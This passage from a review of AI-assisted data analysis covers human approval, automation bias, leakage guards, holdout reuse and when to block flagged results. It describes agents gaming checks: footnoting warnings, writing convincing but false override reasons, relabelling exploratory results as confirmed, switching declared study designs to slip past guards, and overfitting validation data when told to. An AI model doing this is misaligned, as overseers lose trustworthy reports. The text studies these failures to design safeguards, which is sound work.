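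Approvers need access to the data, because the AI's explanation can contain the same mistake as its answer. One question was about how many distinct products bought in November were returned, but the AI counted units. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted the answer because it matched. On another question, about the best-rated Nivea products, a participant searched the original table and found a brand called "Nivea Men" that the AI had left out.

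*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) tested approval at each stage more directly. Eighteen people with data-analysis experience each did six tasks, two on each of three interfaces, using GPT-4 Turbo, which has since been superseded. The first interface was an ordinary chat. The second divided the work into three phases (assumptions, plan and code), and participants could edit each before continuing. The third went one small step at a time, with editable assumptions for each step. The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help, and told participants that their job was to find its mistakes.

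| Interface | Tasks | Times a participant declared a task finished with an error left |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 36 | 13 |
| Phase by phase | 36 | 10 |
| Step by step | 36 | 8 |

Participants felt more in control with the two staged interfaces and found checking easier. The fall from 13 to 8 was not statistically significant, but with only 18 people the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. One participant felt less need to validate the result after inspecting every step. Several avoided correcting early steps because doing so discarded their later edits. A system with staged approvals should preserve those edits so that people aren't discouraged from fixing early errors.

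*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer, and reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. An interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) is a study of ten scientists using Claude Science, Anthropic's research tool, on their own tissue images. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing. The agent produced 75 visualizations, none of them interactive, and four scientists opened the images in a separate viewer to check its work. One who wanted such a view waited 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. The study didn't measure how many errors the scientists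 caught, but it suggests that an approval request should open the relevant data in a tool the approver already uses.

### Approving too readily

The main objection to requiring human approval is that people may approve an analysis without really checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for independent evidence.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on programming tasks. A coding agent gave them correct code, code that passed the available checks but had a silent defect, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. These were programming tasks, but a silent error in a data analysis gives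 an approver just as little warning.

People can also become less careful when an AI system works well. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described checking the system's work at first and then stopping once it seemed reliable. An agent that is right 95% of the time could therefore get less scrutiny than one that is right 70% of the time.

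Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's errors. Hugie and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it agreed with their own initial error. Explanations don't reliably help either. Hugie and colleagues also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

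*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes a design for software built around agents, warns that reviews can get worse when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. This is plausible, but no experiment appears to have varied the number of requests in a data analysis and counted the errors people missed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

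*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, concludes that someone has to establish how reliable human oversight is. Otherwise, an approval can make an unvalidated result look verified. Planted errors could test human approvers as well as reviewer agents.

### Fewer requests and better questions

A system could reasonably ask for approval less often, and ask before steps that nobody can undo. Gu and colleagues' participants got through an average of 2.4 answers in about 40 minutes, or roughly 17 minutes each, even though the questions were short and concerned a single dataset. A person with an hour for a whole analysis could give three minutes to each of twenty requests, or twenty minutes to each of three.

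For most analyses, a person could approve the plan, the opening of the held-out data, and any change after that. The plan would cover the question, the exclusions, the column that identifies each patient or customer, and the choice of model and test. The agent could make smaller decisions alone and log them. Some errors would then surface later, but a data-cleaning error is easy to fix as long as the held-out data is still closed.

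The wording of a request may matter as much as its timing. A person can quickly say yes to "Approve this split?" but has to give a specific answer to "Which column identifies a patient?" Hugie and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overreliance on AI by making people think more deliberately, although participants liked the most effective designs least. A team that chooses an approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore pick one on which people catch fewer errors.

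### Multiverse analysis

An approver also needs to know which decisions deserve the most attention. In a multiverse analysis, the agent lists the reasonable options for each decision, runs every combination, and compares the results.

Suppose the blood-pressure trial has three possible exclusion rules, two kinds of reading (taken at home or in a clinic), and a choice of whether to adjust for each patient's starting blood pressure. That makes 12 versions of the analysis. The table gives an invented average for each option, taken across all the versions that use it.

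| Decision | Average estimate under each option |
|---|---|
| Exclusion rule | −2.2 (keep everyone), −2.9 (below 50% of doses), −4.2 (below 80%) |
| Type of reading | −3.0 (home), −3.2 (clinic) |
| Adjustment for starting blood pressure | −3.1 (no), −3.1 (yes) |

The approver should spend the time on the exclusion rule. Ten decisions with three options each would produce 59,049 versions of the analysis, so for larger problems agents can run a sample of them. The 4,392 immigration models that Miao, Pritchard and Zou collected are such a sample, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. The choice of immigration measure had a large influence. Using the number of immigrants living in a country reduced the odds of a positive estimate by 89%, while using the number arriving raised those odds about fivefold. Adjusting for stable differences between countries reduced the odds by only 25%.

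The middle 95% of the estimates also covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single model. An approver who saw only one model and its interval would therefore greatly underestimate how uncertain the answer was.

A multiverse can mislead if it includes unreasonable options. In the trial, eight of the 12 versions exclude patients for missing doses, so the overall average of −3.1 exaggerates the evidence for the drug. The approver has to remove unreasonable options and shouldn't treat the most common result as the right one.

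Showing the approver all these estimates would also defeat the purpose of blinding. One solution is to run the multiverse only on exploration data, let the approver choose the main analysis, and then run that analysis once on the held-out data. Holding out half of the trial's patients would widen the final confidence interval from about 2.5 to 3.5 on either side of the estimate. If the trial is too small for that, the approver can approve the main analysis from the plan alone and see the multiverse afterwards. The multiverse can then change how cautiously the report words its conclusion, but not which estimate is the main result.

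## When do strict rules block sound analyses?

Software that enforces a rule usually can't make exceptions the way a person who approves a plan can. Some sound methods break common rules by design, and whether they are valid depends on what the analyst wants to claim.

| Method | Rule it breaks | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive learning | No step may learn from test rows | Accuracy on these particular cases | Accuracy of the finished model on a new case |
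| Cross-fitting | A row is either for training or held out | The size of an average effect | Accuracy of a predictive model |
| Rolling forecasts | Test rows never enter the training data | Average error of a model that someone refits every month | Error of a model that nobody updates |

In transductive learning, the analyst already has the cases that need predictions, and the model learns from their inputs but not their outcomes. Suppose a hospital has 300 scans with a diagnosis and 100 without. An agent can group all 400 by similarity and give each undiagnosed scan the most common diagnosis in its group. If doctors later diagnose the 100 scans, the share the agent got right is a fair measure of its accuracy on those scans, because their diagnoses played no part in the grouping. That share may overstate its accuracy on next month's patients, whose scans didn't help form the groups.

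*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* claims that Roth's library rejects no valid workflow within its scope, which is supervised learning on a complete dataset. Transductive learning, which uses the features of test rows during training, looks like a counterexample because the library's preparation and training functions reject test rows.

Cross-fitting is common in studies of cause and effect. Suppose an agent wants to know how much a training course raises wages, and people chose for themselves whether to enrol. It has to adjust for differences in age, education and so on:

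1. It divides the people into halves A and B.
2. On half A, it trains one model to predict wages and another to predict enrolment.
3. In half B, it subtracts the predictions from the actual values, then estimates how the leftover differences in wages relate to the leftover differences in enrolment.
4. It swaps the halves, repeats steps 2 and 3, and averages the two estimates.

Every row serves in both roles, but no model makes predictions for rows it was trained on. A guard that had labelled half B as test data would stop step 4. The analysis would still be valid without that step, but the confidence interval would be about 40% wider because only half of the people would contribute to the estimate. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) reports a simulation in which using the full sample for both roles substantially biased the estimates. Cross-fitting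 removed the bias, and the estimates varied about as much as they did without it. The estimate still depends on the agent having adjusted for everything that affects both enrolment and wages, and no way of splitting the data can check that.

In a rolling forecast, the agent trains on data up to December and forecasts January. It then adds the real January figure, refits the model and forecasts February. The January row is used first for testing and then for training, but each forecast uses only earlier records. The forecasts no longer rely only on earlier records if the agent changes the model after a bad forecast for June and then recalculates the forecasts from January onwards.

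*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a way to let an agent search freely and still get a fair test. The researchers assembled the test data, which covers 2017 to 2025, only after the agent had finished its search. They warn that an agent with internet access could still download such data.

### Preparing the data before the split

In Roth's experiments, scaling all the rows before the split barely changed the scores. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that, in small or wide tables, steps that ignore the outcome can do much more harm when applied before the split. Of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated models, seven had applied such a step to the whole dataset first.

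One of their examples groups rare categories. Suppose an agent predicts customers' spending from their region, and there are 20 equally common regions. Before splitting the data, the agent labels a region "rare" if it has only one customer in the whole table. It then holds out one customer to measure the error. It predicts the overall average for customers in rare regions, and the average of the training customers in the same region for everyone else.

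The table applies Moscovich and Rosset's formulas to this case. The errors are squared, on a scale where the differences between regions have a variance of 1.

| Training customers | Random variation within a region | Validation error | True error on new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 20 | Large (standard deviation 1.5) | 3.72 | 3.28 |
| 200 | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | Large (standard deviation 1.5) | 2.50 | 2.50 |

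The bias arises because the held-out customer counts towards the size of their own region. If the training data contain one other customer from that region, the total is two, so the region isn't rare and the model predicts from that one customer. A new customer wouldn't be in the count, so the same region would be rare.

When spending doesn't vary within a region, one customer's spending predicts the others' perfectly, and the validation error is only half the true error. The validation error is too high when spending varies a lot within a region, where one customer is a worse predictor than the overall average. With 200 customers, almost every region has several, so one more makes no difference.

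In another example, Moscovich and Rosset chose the eight predictors with the highest variance across all rows and then fitted a linear regression. The validation error was too high in every setting they tried. With 100 predictors and 20 to 25 training rows, the model looked worse than always predicting zero, although it was better. An agent that trusted the validation error would have rejected a useful model.

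The bias in these examples disappears as rows are added while the number of predictors or categories stays the same. This fits Roth's results, which came mostly from tables with many more rows than predictors. Moscovich and Rosset used simulated data and call for more research on how much the bias matters in practice. A reasonable guard would therefore block such a step only in tables with few rows per predictor or per category.

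A large dataset doesn't guarantee safety, though. Moscovich and Rosset constructed an artificial step that leaves every row in the dataset unchanged but replaces any other row with a fixed value. With this step, a model can score perfectly in validation and be useless on new cases, however large the dataset is.

When a rule blocks an analysis, the agent can usually fix the problem by refitting the step within each fold and rerunning the analysis. But Moscovich and Rosset point out that data often arrive already processed. The agent can't undo that processing, so a strict guard would end the analysis.

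### Asking the held-out data more than once

Roth's library allows one final test per set of held-out rows. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that repeated tests can also be valid if the answers reveal very little about the held-out rows. Their method, Thresholdout, keeps those rows away from the analyst and works as follows:

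1. The agent submits a question whose answer is an average, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The software calculates the answer on the training rows and on the held-out rows.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, the software returns the training answer.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
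5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

For example, if a model gets 72% right on the training rows and 70% on the held-out rows, the software returns 72%, so the agent learns only that the two figures roughly agree. If another model gets 80% and 65%, the software returns something like 66%, which exposes the overfitting without giving the exact held-out figure. The software also adds noise to the threshold for agreement, so that the agent can't work out the held-out figure by submitting slightly different models. Because the returned figures hardly depend on any single held-out row, the agent can't tailor its next model to the quirks of those rows.

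Dwork and colleagues tested this on pure noise, with 10,000 predictors and 10,000 rows in each set. The analyst picked 500 predictors that correlated with the outcome in the same direction in both the training and held-out sets. The resulting model appeared to be 63% accurate on the ordinary held-out set but was only about 50% accurate on fresh data. With Thresholdout, the accuracy estimate was off by no more than about four percentage points, which was the threshold. In a second dataset, where 20 predictors were related to the outcome, the analyst still found a good model with Thresholdout.

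However, the guarantee requires a lot of held-out data. Suppose an agent may ask 1,000 questions, ten of them may use up the budget, and every answer must be within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues' theorem then requires about 17 million held-out rows. For 1,000 questions fixed in advance, a standard calculation gives about 530 rows. Giving every question its own fresh rows would take only about 530,000. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and their experiment used less noise than the proof requires. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but not that the guarantee holds with 10,000 rows.

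Later work reduced the amount of data needed. In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) studied a related method that adds noise to every answer. Answering 100 times as many questions this way takes only about ten times as many rows, compared with 100 times as many when each question gets separate rows. Earlier proofs made the method worthwhile only for enormous datasets, but Jung and colleagues' proof makes it worthwhile for much smaller ones.

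The best method also depends on how many rounds of questions the agent asks. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), adding noise to every answer suits an analysis with many rounds, in which each question depends on earlier answers, while separate rows or a reusable holdout suit an analysis with few rounds.

An even simpler option is to tell the agent only whether its latest model beat the best one so far. Bertran, Aaron Roth and Wu (2026) tried this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, with agents running on Claude Opus. Across eight datasets, the agents did at least as well with this one-bit feedback as with exact scores.

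The limit on what the agent can learn also limits overfitting. Suppose it submits up to 50 models, and the run ends after seven improvements, counting the first model as one. About 14 million different sequences of "better" and "not better" can end in a seventh improvement. The held-out rows affect the agent's choice only through that sequence, so they can lead it to at most about 14 million different final models. With 5,000 held-out rows, a standard correction for that many possibilities gives the final model a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for the first model. Matching the first model's margin would take about four times as many rows. That is still far fewer than Thresholdout's guarantee requires, but the agent never finds out how good its models are during the search.

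### When is a block worth its cost?

Suppose a flag is right with probability q, an undetected error causes a loss of L, and blocking a sound analysis causes a loss of C. The average loss is qL if the team ignores the flag and (1 − q)C if it blocks the analysis. The team should therefore block when qL is greater than (1 − q)C.

For example, a hospital might be about to use a model to set drug doses when a check flags an error. The check's flags are right 60% of the time. A false alarm would take up a day of an analyst's work (C), and an undetected error would do five times as much harm (L = 5C). The expected loss is 0.6 × 5C = 3C if the hospital ignores the flag and 0.4C if it blocks the analysis, so it should block.

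Now a public health team needs an estimate tonight to decide where to send a limited supply of vaccine. It can correct a wrong estimate tomorrow, but having none tonight would do twice as much harm, so C = 2L. The expected harm is 0.6L from ignoring the flag and 0.4 × 2L, or 0.8L, from blocking the analysis, so the team should let the analysis through with a warning.

Equivalently, a team should block when q, the share of flags that are right, is greater than C/(L + C). This threshold is one in six for the hospital and two in three for the public health team.

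A flag can be technically right and still not justify blocking an analysis. Many of the flags from Yang and colleagues' leakage checker, for example, concerned harmless steps such as scaling a large table. If such an error does a hundredth as much harm as blocking a sound analysis, blocking does more harm than good even when 98% of the flags are right.

The loss from blocking sound work, C, is easy to overlook because nobody sees the result the blocked analysis would have given. Examples include real effects that LORD misses, correct counts that SilentGuard withholds, easy tasks that RADAR may have lost, and large samples that normality checks reject for harmless departures from normality. C is much smaller when the agent gets instructions for fixing the problem along with the refusal.

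Teams will usually have to guess q, because no published study appears to report how often a guard blocks sound data analyses, or how often people or agents override one and turn out to be right. The closest figures come from tests of checkers. About half of the alarms in *ML2B* appear to have been false, compared with one in 41 for Yang and colleagues' checker.

Bertran and colleagues also tested a check for overfitting. They gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data. To detect this overfitting, they gave a fresh agent the training data and a very short description of the strategy, and asked it to match the result. The fresh agent should fail if the original result came from quirks of the validation rows. The check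 caught all the overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones.

If the other 64 checkpoints were all honest, the test raised about 44 flags, of which 38 (86%) were right. But if only 5% of a team's analyses were overfitted, the same test would flag 50 overfitted analyses and about 86 honest ones in every 1,000, so only 37% of the flags would be right. At that rate, the hospital should still block flagged analyses, but the public health team shouldn't. A team therefore can't take q from a published test without considering how often its own agents make the error.

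### Ways to allow exceptions

There are options between a guard that blocks everything and one that allows everything, but an agent that writes its own justifications can abuse any of them.

| Remedy | How an agent could abuse it | What would limit the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Mention it in a footnote and report the number anyway | Send the warning to a person before releasing the number |
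| Override with a recorded reason | Write a plausible reason for any analysis | Accept only reasons that someone other than the agent can check |
| Exploratory mode, whose results can't count as confirmed | Search there, then run the winner again on the same rows as a "confirmation" | Confirm only on rows that the exploratory mode never used |
| Rules for each study design | Declare whichever design allows the step it wants | Have a person declare the design before the agent gets the data |

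A warning never stops a sound analysis, so it suits flags that are often wrong or seldom matter. However, Dip and colleagues found that warnings do little to restrain an agent working alone.

Allowing overrides with a recorded reason lets unusual but valid methods through, and a reviewer can read why each rule was overridden. But language models can write a convincing reason for almost anything. An agent whose scaling step has been refused could write, "This analysis is transductive, so learning from the test rows is appropriate." That reason is good if the hospital only wants diagnoses for its 100 scans, but not if it plans to use the finished model next year, and a reviewer can't tell from the sentence alone which is true.

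A better form would require stating what the report will claim. If the claim covers only accuracy on these 100 scans, the software can print that restriction next to the result. For a step such as scaling, the software can also run the analysis both ways. If the two scores are nearly equal, the exception made little difference. The team should decide beforehand which score is the main one, because otherwise the agent could report whichever is higher.

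Overrides should also be narrow. Roth describes the setting that turns off all the library's guards as an explicit exit that others can audit, and a reader of the code can find it. But an agent that used this setting because it had a good reason to scale all the rows could then also test on the same held-out rows twenty times.

An exploratory mode makes a false alarm less harmful, because the analyst still gets a result with a weaker label. The public health team could use an exploratory estimate tonight and confirm it later. The agent could undermine the label by writing that the data "strongly indicate" an effect, so the software itself should attach the label to every number. The main drawback is that confirmation needs data that the exploratory analysis didn't use. A small study may have none left, so a sound finding could stay exploratory until someone runs another study.

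Separate rules for each study design work well for methods such as cross-fitting and rolling forecasts, which break the usual rules in predictable ways. For a rolling forecast, the software would allow test rows into the training data only after the model had forecast them. For cross-fitting, it would let the two halves of the data swap roles but reject any prediction for a row the model was trained on. These rules are as strict as the ones they replace, so allowing these methods doesn't create a general exception.

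Some tools already work partly this way. Roth's library has separate versions of "split" for dated and grouped data, and Roth's advice also depends on sample size. For 30 to 199 rows, for example, Roth recommends cross-validation with at most three models. But someone has to write the rules for each design, so a new method would have none. The software could run it in exploratory mode until someone decides which rules should apply.

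If the software refuses an analysis declared as "prediction", an agent that can declare the design itself could try "forecast" and then "transductive". If a person can't declare the design, the software should at least record the agent's first choice before the agent opens the data and list any later change in the report.
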